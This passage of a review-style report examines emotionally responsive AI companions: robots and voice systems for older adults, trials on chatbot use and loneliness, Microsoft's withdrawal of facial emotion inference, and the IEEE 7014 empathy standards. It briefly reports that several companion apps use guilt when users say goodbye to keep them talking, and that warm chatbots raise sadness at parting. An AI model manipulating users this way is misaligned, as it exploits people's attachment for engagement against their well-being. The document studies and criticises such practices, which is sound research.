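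Thirty-three of the 35 participants found the robot friendly, and several called it sweet or cute. But it looked like a child and asked adult questions, including some about satisfaction with life. One person said the "childish appearance and non-childish questions do not match". Another felt as if he were on a telephone hotline and getting nowhere. Few participants wanted the robot's attention. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest a more mature look and voice for such conversations. This might also make the robot less patronising. López Camuñas and colleagues list infantilising users among the risks of this technology.

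Yamamoto and colleagues also report that people smiled at the robot about as much as at the human. Software classified 14 participants as happy for more than half of the conversation with the robot, and 13 for more than half of the conversation with the human. The same software labelled people as sad or disgusted when they were concentrating on a question. The researchers sensibly discounted those labels, but they took the "happy" ones as a sign that participants had accepted the robot. Those smiles could have been politeness or amusement.

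The claim that participants were more relaxed with the robot is even weaker. Their heart rates were slightly lower, such as 76 beats per minute against 79 in one group, but the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.12 in the first conversation and 0.19 in the second). A slightly lower heart rate could also mean that people were less interested. Every participant met both partners, so comparing each person's two conversations would have been a more sensitive test than comparing different people at each stage.

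### Who counts as an older adult, and who is missing

All of these studies recruited "older adults", mostly by age. In *Not Just a Number*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 222 papers on older people from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. About 84% defined the group by a minimum age, an age range or both. Of those with a stated definition, roughly half started at 65, a quarter at 60 and a few at 50. Half of all the papers covered an age span of about 20 years, and 57 had no upper limit.

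A 63-year-old who still works and a 90-year-old who has lost most of her hearing can both count as older adults, but a voice companion would suit them very differently. Knowles and colleagues propose that researchers consider factors such as physical and cognitive ability, family role, experience with technology, and interests, as well as age. For MeBo, whether someone lives alone, hears well or enjoys talking about the past would matter more than whether they have turned 65.

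Only six of the 222 papers looked at how older people see the category "older people". Those papers found that people often distance themselves from it and design for frailer "other older adults" instead of themselves. This may have happened with MeBo. Some participants, when asked who would use it, described people who were isolated or had no access to friends or family. These answers are guesses about other people, so designers should check them with people in that situation.

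The people who might need a companion most are also the likeliest to be missing:

- **People with dementia.** Yamamoto and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosis or a low score on a memory and thinking test, and the virtual coach project recruited only healthy people who lived independently. Knowles and colleagues found that many papers on dementia deliberately set themselves apart from research on ageing, so lessons from one field may not reach the other.
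- **People who are offline.** Both MeBo studies took place by video call, and the second recruited through an online research platform. The Australian workshops required basic technology skills and a trip to a university campus.
- **People who speak other languages.** All of MeBo's participants were native English speakers in the United States, and most were white.
- **People with poor hearing.** The robot study excluded them, and the virtual coach project required good hearing, with hearing aids allowed. Yet hearing loss is one of the commonest reasons why a conversation becomes difficult in old age.

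López Camuñas and colleagues recruited their 16 interviewees at a health centre that runs group sessions to reduce isolation among older people. Recruiting this way takes more effort, but it reaches people a university mailing list would miss.

### Consent when memory or judgement fades

Participants said they trusted MeBo more because they could delete things. That control depends on remembering what the system holds and judging what it might reveal. A person with dementia may gradually lose both abilities, while the system keeps everything it has learned. Rahman and colleagues raise one version of this problem, in which a user forgets an event that a daughter remembers and MeBo has recorded. MeBo doesn't contradict the user and keeps both the past and the present account, but the researchers leave open whether relatives should handle such moments instead.

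*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) draws on relational autonomy, an idea from feminist philosophy. It holds that people can remain autonomous while relying on others, if the others carry out what the person decided. A user could therefore settle important questions early, such as which memories the family may hear, who may change the settings later and when to switch the system off.

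Early decisions can still conflict with what the person wants later. A man who agreed to a companion while he was well may later become upset whenever it speaks. His present distress should be enough reason to turn it off, because doing so does little harm and is reversible. But if he once said that his daughters must not hear about his first marriage, the companion should not tell them just because he no longer objects, since nobody can undo the disclosure. A sensible rule would let the person's present wishes stop the system at any time, but keep their earlier limits on sharing.

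Asking for consent once is also not enough. Staff could ask again in a short sentence at the start of each session, and treat turning away or agitation as a refusal. Researchers look for assent in a three-year-old in a similar way, but an adult has decades of known preferences, which carers should use. Carers should say plainly each time that the companion is a machine. One MeBo participant, with no reported memory problems, said "you almost forget" because it was so responsive.

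Emotion recognition makes consent harder because people want some say in how others see them. An quotes an older person who would like such systems "to tell whoever that I'm a happy person". A device that reported low moods to a doctor or a son would take that choice away, even if its reports were accurate. Other older people wanted to control what the device shared with healthcare providers, and to be able to turn off its reminders and the device itself.

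In a shared home such as a nursing home, a companion could also pick up the voices of a roommate, a visitor or a nurse, none of whom chose it. In a review of research on conversational systems for older adults' health, An found no study that explicitly examined how people could use them responsibly in such settings.

### Would a companion replace human contact?

Many older people raise this objection themselves. One person in the MeBo design sessions found it "almost sad talking to a box" about memories, with nobody to share them with. People who met the robot said it was no substitute for a human. Zhao, Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research in which many people preferred to think of robots as assistants rather than companions.

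Supporters reply that without these robots, older adults would often have nobody. Yamamoto and colleagues cite a forecast that Germany could be short of up to 700,000 nursing staff by 2049, and hope robots can take over routine tasks such as health surveys. That would help if nurses spent the time saved with patients. But a care home could also use the robot to manage with fewer nurses, leaving residents with less human contact than before. Buyers should therefore decide in advance how to use the hours it saves.

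MeBo could also increase or reduce contact between family members. A recording of a grandfather's story might prompt his granddaughter to call him and ask for more, or she might read his journal instead of calling. Researchers could count calls and visits before and after a family gets the system, which would test the objection more directly than asking people how connected they feel.

The evidence that companions help is mixed, and little of it concerns emotion recognition. Yamamoto and colleagues cite studies in which Paro, a robot seal that people stroke, improved mood and engagement in dementia care. Paro doesn't need to converse or identify emotions. Ryan, a robot for people with depression or dementia, uses emotion recognition. López Camuñas and colleagues report that users found its empathic behaviour more engaging and likeable, but that the improvements were not statistically significant.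 Rahman and colleagues add that faster, more accurate and more natural conversation has not always strengthened companionship in robot studies.

People with dementia can also speak for themselves. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of the companion MindTalker, in which people with early-stage dementia valued the system, wanted it to be more consistent and personal, and stressed that human relationships were irreplaceable. A fair trial of such a companion would therefore compare it with no help and with a weekly phone call from a person to talk about old photographs. If the calls did more good, a care service could pay for them instead.

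## Chatbots and emotional well-being: a four-week trial

MeBo's simulated year lasted 90 minutes, and many tests of emotionally responsive assistants are much shorter. People hear a few replies or talk to the system for a few minutes, then rate how empathetic it seemed.

Sympatheia, a voice assistant built at Columbia University, responds to the user's speech and can also take in two numbers for valence and arousal, which might come from a camera or a body sensor. In *Sympatheia*, Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people recruited online to rate its replies and those of six other systems. The raters heard replies to neutral questions, knew which emotion the user was supposed to be feeling, and scored from 1 to 5 how well each reply suited that emotion. Sympatheia averaged 3.86, the next best system 3.32, and the model that Sympatheia was built on 2.23.

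This is a reasonable test of whether an assistant can change its response when it knows the user's emotion. But the raters judged replies to somebody else's supposed feelings, and each rated only six questions, so each system received only about ten ratings for each of the 12 emotions. Dindar and colleagues say that people still need to judge the assistant in long, spontaneous conversations.

Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026), in *Closing the Affective Loop*, tested a robot that tracks the emotion in a person's words and face, and in its own replies. Five people talked to it for five minutes, and to a version without the emotion tracking for another five. Their average rating was 5.10 out of 7 with the tracking and 4.75 without it. Agreement that the robot "comforts me when I am upset" was 5.4 with the tracking and 5.2 without it, a difference equal to one person giving one more point.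 Both versions scored 5.6 for showing empathy.

In the robot's logs, participants' next remark after a negative one was less negative every time with the tracking and 72% of the time without it. However, people who have just said something very negative often say something milder next, whatever the robot does. Across all remarks, participants' words became very slightly more negative with the tracking. Neither this study nor the ratings of Sympatheia could show how talking to such a system every day for a month affects someone.

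### ChatGPT for 28 days

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a trial long enough to look for such effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which gave nine groups of about 109 people.

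The trial had four outcomes, all based on questionnaires:

- Loneliness.
- Socialisation, meaning contact with other people such as family and friends.
- Emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as needing it for comfort or reassurance.
- Problematic use, meaning use that has become compulsive or unhealthy.

The last two outcomes matter because a chatbot could cheer someone up every evening and still leave them unable to cope without it, and a mood rating after each conversation would not show this.

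The randomised conditions had no significant effect on any of the outcomes. Outcomes did not differ detectably between the engaging voice and plain text, or between personal conversations and the other kinds. But participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also tended to report more dependence and problematic use.

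A result of "no significant effect" does not rule out effects too small for the trial to detect reliably. Comparing two modes, with about 327 people in each, gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Comparing two of the nine groups gives the same chance only for a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make the trial somewhat more sensitive. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect of voice, but it could easily have missed a small one.

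Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it also can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

### What the researchers didn't randomise

Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is hard to interpret. Heavy use could make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Lonely people could also use it more because they have fewer people to talk to. Or something else, such as a move to a new city, could cause both. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily cause harm.

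The same problem can return in the randomised comparison. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that in this trial voice was associated with better well-being than text when they controlled for how long people used the chatbot. But the mode may have affected how long people used it, so controlling for time may not make the comparison fairer.

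Suppose that neither text nor voice affects loneliness. Each group has 50 lonely people, who score 60 on a loneliness scale, and 50 contented people, who score 40. Only the lonely people use text heavily. Voice is more fun, so 25 of the contented people use it heavily too.

| Average loneliness | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60 | 53 |
| Light users | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 |

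Among heavy users, voice seems to reduce loneliness by 7 points, but probably only because it attracted happier people. The unadjusted comparison in the bottom row found no significant difference. It deserves more weight because it compares the groups as the researchers assigned them, though it doesn't prove that voice had no advantage.

Following people for longer can show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When people used social chatbots more, they later tended to report more emotional isolation, measured with one question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's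 *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn describes a possible cycle in which lonelier people turn to AI for company and may become lonelier as a result. The evidence that they become lonelier comes only from the one-question measure.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a study of people who use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower well-being about a year later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, which depends on correctly modelling who leaves and why. People who had made friends and lost interest in the app might well have ignored the second survey, and so might people who had become too unhappy to reply.

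*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyses what people say to their AI companions and finds that dependence often means turning to the companion more and more for reassurance or help with personal difficulties. One participant felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". This person seems to have been isolated before they began venting to the AI, though the venting may not have helped.

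The best way to find out whether heavy chatbot use causes harm would be to randomise how much people use one. Making people talk to a chatbot for an hour a day could harm some of them, so a safer trial would recruit people who already do this and ask a random half to cut down. If that half became less lonely than the rest, heavy use was probably contributing to their loneliness.

### Real use of ChatGPT

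Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT use outside a trial. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT in real time. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Over three months, they followed about 6,000 heavy users and ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations.

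They also offered both groups a short survey and received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group agreed with the statements about friendship and comfort. The survey probably missed many of the people who used voice most, because it appeared as a pop-up on the website and the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

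Most conversations the researchers analysed were neutral or about practical tasks. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and an average for all users would not show how these people differed. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem for one in a thousand would have affected 400,000 people.

The classifiers were prompts to a language model. Five checked a conversation for broad themes, such as loneliness or possible dependence. Another 20 checked for details, such as whether ChatGPT called the user "honey" or "sweetie", but ran only if a related theme had come up. The model's answers were yes, no or unsure. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels.

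Not letting anyone read the conversations protects users' privacy, but it also limits what the study can show. If a classifier labelled a conversation as lonely, nobody could check whether the user was lonely or was writing fiction about a lonely character. Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and found that the labels correlated with users' survey answers. They present the results as descriptions of general patterns, which seems right. The classifiers also worked only on English and used transcripts of the voice conversations, so they missed tone of voice.

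Longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. Phang and colleagues applied the detailed classifiers to every message in the trial and flagged a whole conversation if any of its messages was flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63% of those with 100. Heavy users could therefore look more emotional just because they talk for longer. Phang and colleagues recognise this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

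Users' privacy is also at some risk even when no person reads their words. The researchers linked the labels to internal account identifiers to follow people over time. A record that an account's owner seems lonely or dependent is sensitive in itself, much like an employer's record of a worker's moods. A company could use it to protect that person or to sell them something.

### Trials that found benefits, and trials that didn't

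*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial with the kind of comparison the ChatGPT trial lacked. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Fellow students have the big advantage that they might meet in person, but the result is still a good reason to put lonely students in touch with each other before offering them a chatbot.

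*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a similar result. After 21 days, loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between people who talked to a companion chatbot daily and people who played word games. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two, which could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to be sociable or left them wanting more company. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is some evidence against the worry that companions are addictive, though the participants hadn't sought out a companion themselves.

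Making a chatbot more empathetic can also change people's feelings about it without changing their behavior. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared an empathetic exercise coach with a plainer version over six weeks. Participants trusted the empathetic coach more, and step counts tended to be better with it, but the differences in weekly changes weren't statistically significant. Eighteen people dropped out, so the study may have been too small to find a modest benefit.

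The clearest benefit comes from a chatbot with a narrow task. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup in one session, while a control group only answered survey questions in an app. The session led to a lasting drop in distress, so people did not need to keep using the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot 6.26 out of 7 for empathy, while the control group rated the app 4.78, and 62% reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of the control group. It is hard to say how much the empathy mattered, because a conversation differs from a survey in many other ways.

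The evidence for longer mental health support is weaker. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed people for their first four weeks with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health. Measures such as life satisfaction and sleep improved by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. The study had no control group, and people often look for help when they feel unusually bad, so many would have felt somewhat better a month later anyway. Three of the four authors list Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, as their employer.

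People who used Ash on more days had slightly better outcomes in the Ash study, whereas heavy ChatGPT users had worse ones. The two chatbots may have different effects, but people who feel that Ash is helping are more likely to keep using it, and lonely people may be more likely to spend hours on ChatGPT. Neither pattern shows what would happen if the same person used the chatbot more.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

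*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest and most informative trial. The researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants got one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. To make these versions, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest in the user, and added or subtracted different amounts of it. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional or political topics.

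The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale unless it says otherwise.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
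| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

People enjoyed the warm versions more at first, but this advantage shrank by 62% as they got used to them and grew to like the colder ones. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues call this a gap between liking and wanting, and compare it with addictions, in which people may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

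The estimates for health are also precise. On average, a month with a warm chatbot made almost no difference to emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). People who talked about emotional subjects ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated politics. Fang and colleagues' trial would probably have missed a difference this small. The difference seems too small to worry most individuals, but it is surprising that daily talks about feelings did no good.

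Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who might be becoming dependent. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, but about 25% would have shown this pattern if ratings had changed at random. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. That may show attachment or just politeness. People who had talked to it for a month were more likely to say goodbye than people who had talked to it once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

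These results come from a general sample of adults and an older, general-purpose model, so a chatbot trained for therapy might do better and an isolated person might do worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Like many such studies, it can't easily separate cause from effect, but it covers people whose results an average can hide.

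Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's preferences in single interactions, when relationship-seeking AI appeals most. A developer who compared their chatbots on appeal after one session would choose a warm version without learning that its appeal would fade or that people would grow sadder to leave it. Some products also try to keep people from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt when people said goodbye. These tactics kept people talking longer.

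A reply can therefore deserve its high rating and still be part of a bad pattern. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot could say that this sounds painful and that it is always there for her, or it could be a little less soothing and ask whether she has thought of calling her sister. Raters might reasonably prefer the comforting reply every time. Yet after three months of comforting conversations, she could still not have spoken to her sister. Researchers would have to ask her about her sister as well as the chatbot to notice this.

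## Voluntary rules: Microsoft's withdrawn feature and the IEEE empathy standards

Developers can limit their own products without a law requiring it. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its face-analysis service, Azure Face, would stop inferring people's emotions. Two years later the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards such as those behind Wi-Fi, published a standard for machines that imitate empathy. Both sets of rules applied only by choice or contract.

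### What Microsoft withdrew

Other companies build Azure Face into their own software, which sends Microsoft a photograph and gets back information about the faces in it. That information used to include emotion labels. Almost any customer could get access, so one company could use the labels to test film trailers and another to screen job applicants.

Microsoft (2022) cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of making inferences that hold across uses, regions and groups of people, and heightened worries about privacy. The first two reasons resemble objections Barrett and colleagues had raised three years earlier. In a separate post for customers, Microsoft added that people could misuse such labels to stereotype others, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

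| Feature of the service | What changed |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup | Closed to new customers on 21 June 2022, and to existing ones after 30 June 2023 |
| Recognising whose face it is | New customers had to apply, and existing ones had a year to get approval |
| Finding a face, its landmarks and the angle of the head | Still open to everyone |

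Microsoft's withdrawals included beard detection, which software can do quite reliably, so inaccuracy can't have been the only reason for them. Similarly, a more accurate emotion classifier would weaken the scientific objections to emotion recognition but not those about privacy and misuse. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, discusses the dangers of emotion recognition that works and defends the social value of emotional expressions.

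Microsoft kept emotion inference for what it called controlled accessibility scenarios, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The app gives a blind person the same chance as a sighted person to notice a friend's smile and guess what it means. The user also knows the situation and can ask the friend what is going on, which a company sorting thousands of photographs can't do. These differences support an exception that otherwise looks inconsistent, because a face is no better a guide to feelings when the user is blind. The exception is easiest to defend if the app reports the smile and leaves the user to interpret it. The friend is still a data subject, though, and may not know that the phone is analysing their face.

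Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University who runs a research group on emotional AI, welcomed the withdrawal but thought it was limited. In Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, McStay points out that the withdrawal covered one service, and that Microsoft promised only to analyse its other emotion systems carefully. McStay suspected it was an easy win, since the product didn't work and was damaging the company's reputation. Microsoft had a 2020 patent on scoring meetings using participants' expressions and physiological states, as well as the temperature and the comfort of the seats. McStay wanted the company to stop processing data about emotion altogether.

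### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft presented the change as the result of its own rules. According to Fortune (2022), it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page document, on the same day. The first version had been internal. The standard (Microsoft, 2022) sets 17 goals, each with requirements that product teams must meet, and some of these directly concern emotion recognition.

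A team must complete an impact assessment early, usually while defining the product, and get it approved before development starts. It must then update the assessment at least once a year, and whenever it adds a use or moves to a new stage of release. If the system could affect someone's legal position or opportunities, seriously injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights, the team must also report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI. Software that labels job applicants nervous would have to be reported because it could affect their chances of being hired.

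The "fit for purpose" goal goes further than an accuracy test by requiring the team to document how well the system's inputs and outputs represent their intended concepts, and how far the results will generalise. For an anger detector, that means explaining why a lowered brow should count as anger. If the evidence doesn't support a use, the team must close the gap, discontinue the system, or stop advertising that use and tell existing customers.

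Microsoft's handling of two other products at the time shows why it discontinued this feature instead of improving it. After a 2020 study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones, Microsoft brought in a sociolinguist and began collecting more varied recordings. It also restricted who could buy its voice-cloning service, which worked well enough for impostors to use. More data can help software that mishears some accents, and a list of approved customers can keep out impostors, but neither would fix this feature, because a scowl does not prove that someone is angry.

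The template that Microsoft (2022) released for teams to fill in has weaknesses, however. Teams rate how complex their task is, and sorting things into a few subjective categories counts as moderately complex. The ground truth for such tasks is typically the answer that most evaluators give. An emotion classifier fits this description, so a team could conclude that agreement among crowdworkers is sufficient ground truth. Such agreement can mislead, as with Kaur and colleagues' office software, which did well against crowdworkers' labels and badly against people's diaries.

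Teams must also list everyone the system affects, with the likely benefits and harms for each. The form has no space to record whether anyone asked these people. At the end, reviewers confirm that different kinds of expert from within the team contributed, such as engineers, designers and data scientists. A team that talked to fifty call-centre workers could submit much the same form as a team that only imagined how the system would affect them.

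### What customers can buy now

Microsoft has since extended the restriction beyond faces in photographs. Version 2.0 of its code of conduct for AI services, dated April 2025, forbids customers from using the services to infer emotions from people's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial expressions, facial movements and speech patterns. The code covers the language models that Microsoft resells as well as its face and speech services, so customers may not use a chatbot built on those models to infer emotions from photographs of faces either.

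The code doesn't count the position of the mouth as a sensitive attribute, so a customer can apparently detect a smile but not conclude that the person is happy. Barrett and colleagues draw the same distinction between detecting movements and inferring feelings. It is less clear whether the rule covers written words. The maker of a tutor like MathBuddy couldn't use these services to infer a pupil's mood from a webcam, but might still be able to infer it from typed messages.

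Microsoft can cut off customers who break the code, which gives the code more force than a statement of principles. But Microsoft decides when to do this, and outsiders can't easily tell how often it does. The code applies to customers and not to Microsoft's own products, so it only partly meets McStay's demand.

Microsoft's main competitors didn't follow it in 2022. Amazon's Rekognition service labelled faces with emotions such as "happy", "calm" and "angry", and Google's Cloud Vision estimated how likely it was that a face showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Both still did so in early 2025. Amazon warned customers that its labels described only how a face looked, not what the person felt, but customers could ignore the warning. Customers who lost Microsoft's feature could switch to either service. The withdrawal therefore changed Microsoft's responsibilities more than it changed what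 employers or advertisers could do.

### Guidance written by researchers

*Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2021) surveys commercial uses and proposes 12 guidelines for the whole field. Its contributors were mostly Microsoft staff, but also included Rosalind Picard. The four groups of guidelines cover how developers describe the results, whether people have given informed consent, how well the system suits the people it is used on and the setting, and what happens when it goes wrong.

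Desmond Ong's *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates developers, who build a system, from operators, who use it. Developers owe "provable beneficence", so they must show that the system is effective. Operators owe "responsible stewardship" of the data they collect and the decisions they base on it. Saif Mohammad's *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2022) is the longest of the three, with 50 considerations to discuss before building anything. Unlike the other two, it begins by asking why anyone should automate the task at all.

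A hypothetical example shows what such guidance adds to a test score. Suppose a company sells software that listens to patients' phone calls to a doctor's surgery and flags anyone who sounds low, so that a nurse can ring back. The surgery gets 2,000 calls a month, 100 of them from patients who really are low. The software correctly flags 80 of these and wrongly flags 190 of the other calls, so its accuracy is 89.5%, which sounds high.

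Under Ong's framework, the developer has to show that patients benefit. At 15 minutes a call, the nurse would need about 68 hours a month to follow up all 270 flags. A nurse with 30 hours could make 120 calls. If the nurse chose flagged patients at random, those calls would reach about 36 of the 100 patients who are low, and even these 36 might gain nothing from the call. The developer would need to compare patients who got calls with similar patients who didn't, and to compare the software with a receptionist who asks, "How have you been feeling?"

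The software might also work less well for some patients. Many people who ring a doctor are old, and Palmero and colleagues found that software often misses emotion in older voices. Parkinson's disease can make a voice flat and quiet, so the software might flag a contented man with Parkinson's every time he rings. A benchmark of healthy young speakers would not reveal either problem.

The surgery, as the operator, has a different set of questions to answer:

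- Can a patient refuse the analysis and still get an appointment?
- Does a flag go into the medical record, where an insurer might one day see it?
- What happens when a daughter rings on her father's behalf, and the software analyses her?
- Can a patient who says "I'm fine, I had a cold" get the flag removed?

Separating the two roles is especially helpful when a product is put to a new use. Suppose the surgery gets busy and starts giving flagged patients the earliest appointments, although the developer tested the software only for choosing whom to ring. Ong's framework makes the surgery responsible for the new decision. The developer still has to say what it has shown the software to be good for, and Hernandez and colleagues' advice on describing results would help.

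The framework doesn't specify how much benefit is enough, or whether 80 useful flags justify 190 unnecessary calls. Patients at the surgery could help to decide, and some might like an unexpected call from a nurse. But someone has to ask them, and a developer can satisfy most of this guidance on paper without meeting any patients.

### IEEE 7014: explaining a system from design to retirement

A standard turns this kind of advice into something a company can claim to follow. IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), or IEEE 7014, covers the development, deployment and retirement of systems that try to emulate aspects of human empathy. It took five years from project approval to publication, and anyone can download it free for personal use. According to the working group's IEEE page, it includes systems that identify, measure,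 respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states, which makes it much broader than a rule about faces. Superpower Glass, Gabbo and the phone software in the example would all fit that description.

In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), members of the working group say they didn't think it was their place to prescribe one correct set of ethics, but recognised that guidance too open to interpretation might be too weak or help companies with "ethical whitewashing". Some members believed in universal ethical answers, others thought ethics depended on context, and they never reconciled the two views. They settled on a mixture of requirements and self-assessment tools.

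Ben Bland, who chaired the group, describes the standard in Pondering AI's *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland*. It mainly requires detailed openness throughout a system's life, both about how the system works and about the reasons for ethical choices. The people who build, manage or deploy the system have to explain what it is for, what else it can probably do, why they chose this technology and why they think it suits these users. They should also explain whether it is right to release it to everybody. In an earlier IEEE article, *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, Bland holds system makers responsible for explaining to anyone the system might affect how and why it selects emotional data, builds models from it and acts on them.

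Applied to the surgery's phone software, this approach would call for something like the following:

| Stage | What the company would have to explain |
|---|---|
| Design | Why it wants to detect low mood from voices when staff could ask patients |
| Training | Whose recordings it used, who labelled them, and what "low" means |
| Release | Why it sells to any surgery, including those with no nurse to ring back |
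| Use | What the software does with a flag, and how the results compare with the company's claims |
| Retirement | What happens to the recordings, and to patients who have come to rely on the calls |

The written explanations are the main evidence the approach produces. In Bland's view, people in a position to judge can later compare them with what happened. If the company claimed that flags would never affect appointments, but they did, a court or a customer could ask whether the company should have foreseen this. If nobody could have predicted the harm, the company is less to blame. This could work quite well after something has gone wrong, if the records are detailed and outsiders can obtain them.

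It does less before then. Explaining a decision to people isn't the same as consulting them about it, since a company could clearly tell every patient why it had ignored their objections. The early members wanted to protect people who usually have no say in how technology is built and regulated, but when they proposed testing the standard with focus groups, their examples of participants were skilled AI developers and data scientists. They acknowledged such gaps, calling their efforts at inclusion a work in progress. A later toolkit for explaining systems also began with developers, then turned to policymakers and investigators, and only after that began to involve end users and the wider public.

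### IEEE 7014.1: assistants that seem to care

While the group was writing, chatbots made part of its work harder. Bland had started out with systems that matched a measured signal, such as heart rate, to a model of emotion. A large language model can respond sympathetically to a sad message without producing an emotion label. Bland calls this implicit empathy. A rule about emotion labels does not cover it, and *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) argues that international guidance can help fill the gap because it can be more detailed and anticipate problems.

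The IEEE (2026) extension, IEEE 7014.1, applies to general-purpose AI sold as a companion, personal AI, co-pilot, agent or assistant. The IEEE's standards board approved it in February 2026, and it came out in June. It is a "recommended practice", the IEEE's term for a document made up mostly of recommendations rather than requirements. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* reports that around 70 experts wrote the standard's 29 recommendations, which apply from a system's first concept to its retirement. They cover manipulation, flattery, emotional dependence, children, sexual interaction, people in crisis and "ghostbots" that imitate the dead.

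McStay, who chaired this second group, explains its central idea in *Intimate Functionality* (2026). Weak empathy means sensing, profiling and responding to someone's emotional state without felt experience. Strong empathy, the human kind, adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. A system with emulated empathy has only the weak kind but appears to have the strong kind. McStay says that all of today's systems emulate empathy in this way, and that the main harm comes when users confuse weak empathy with strong.

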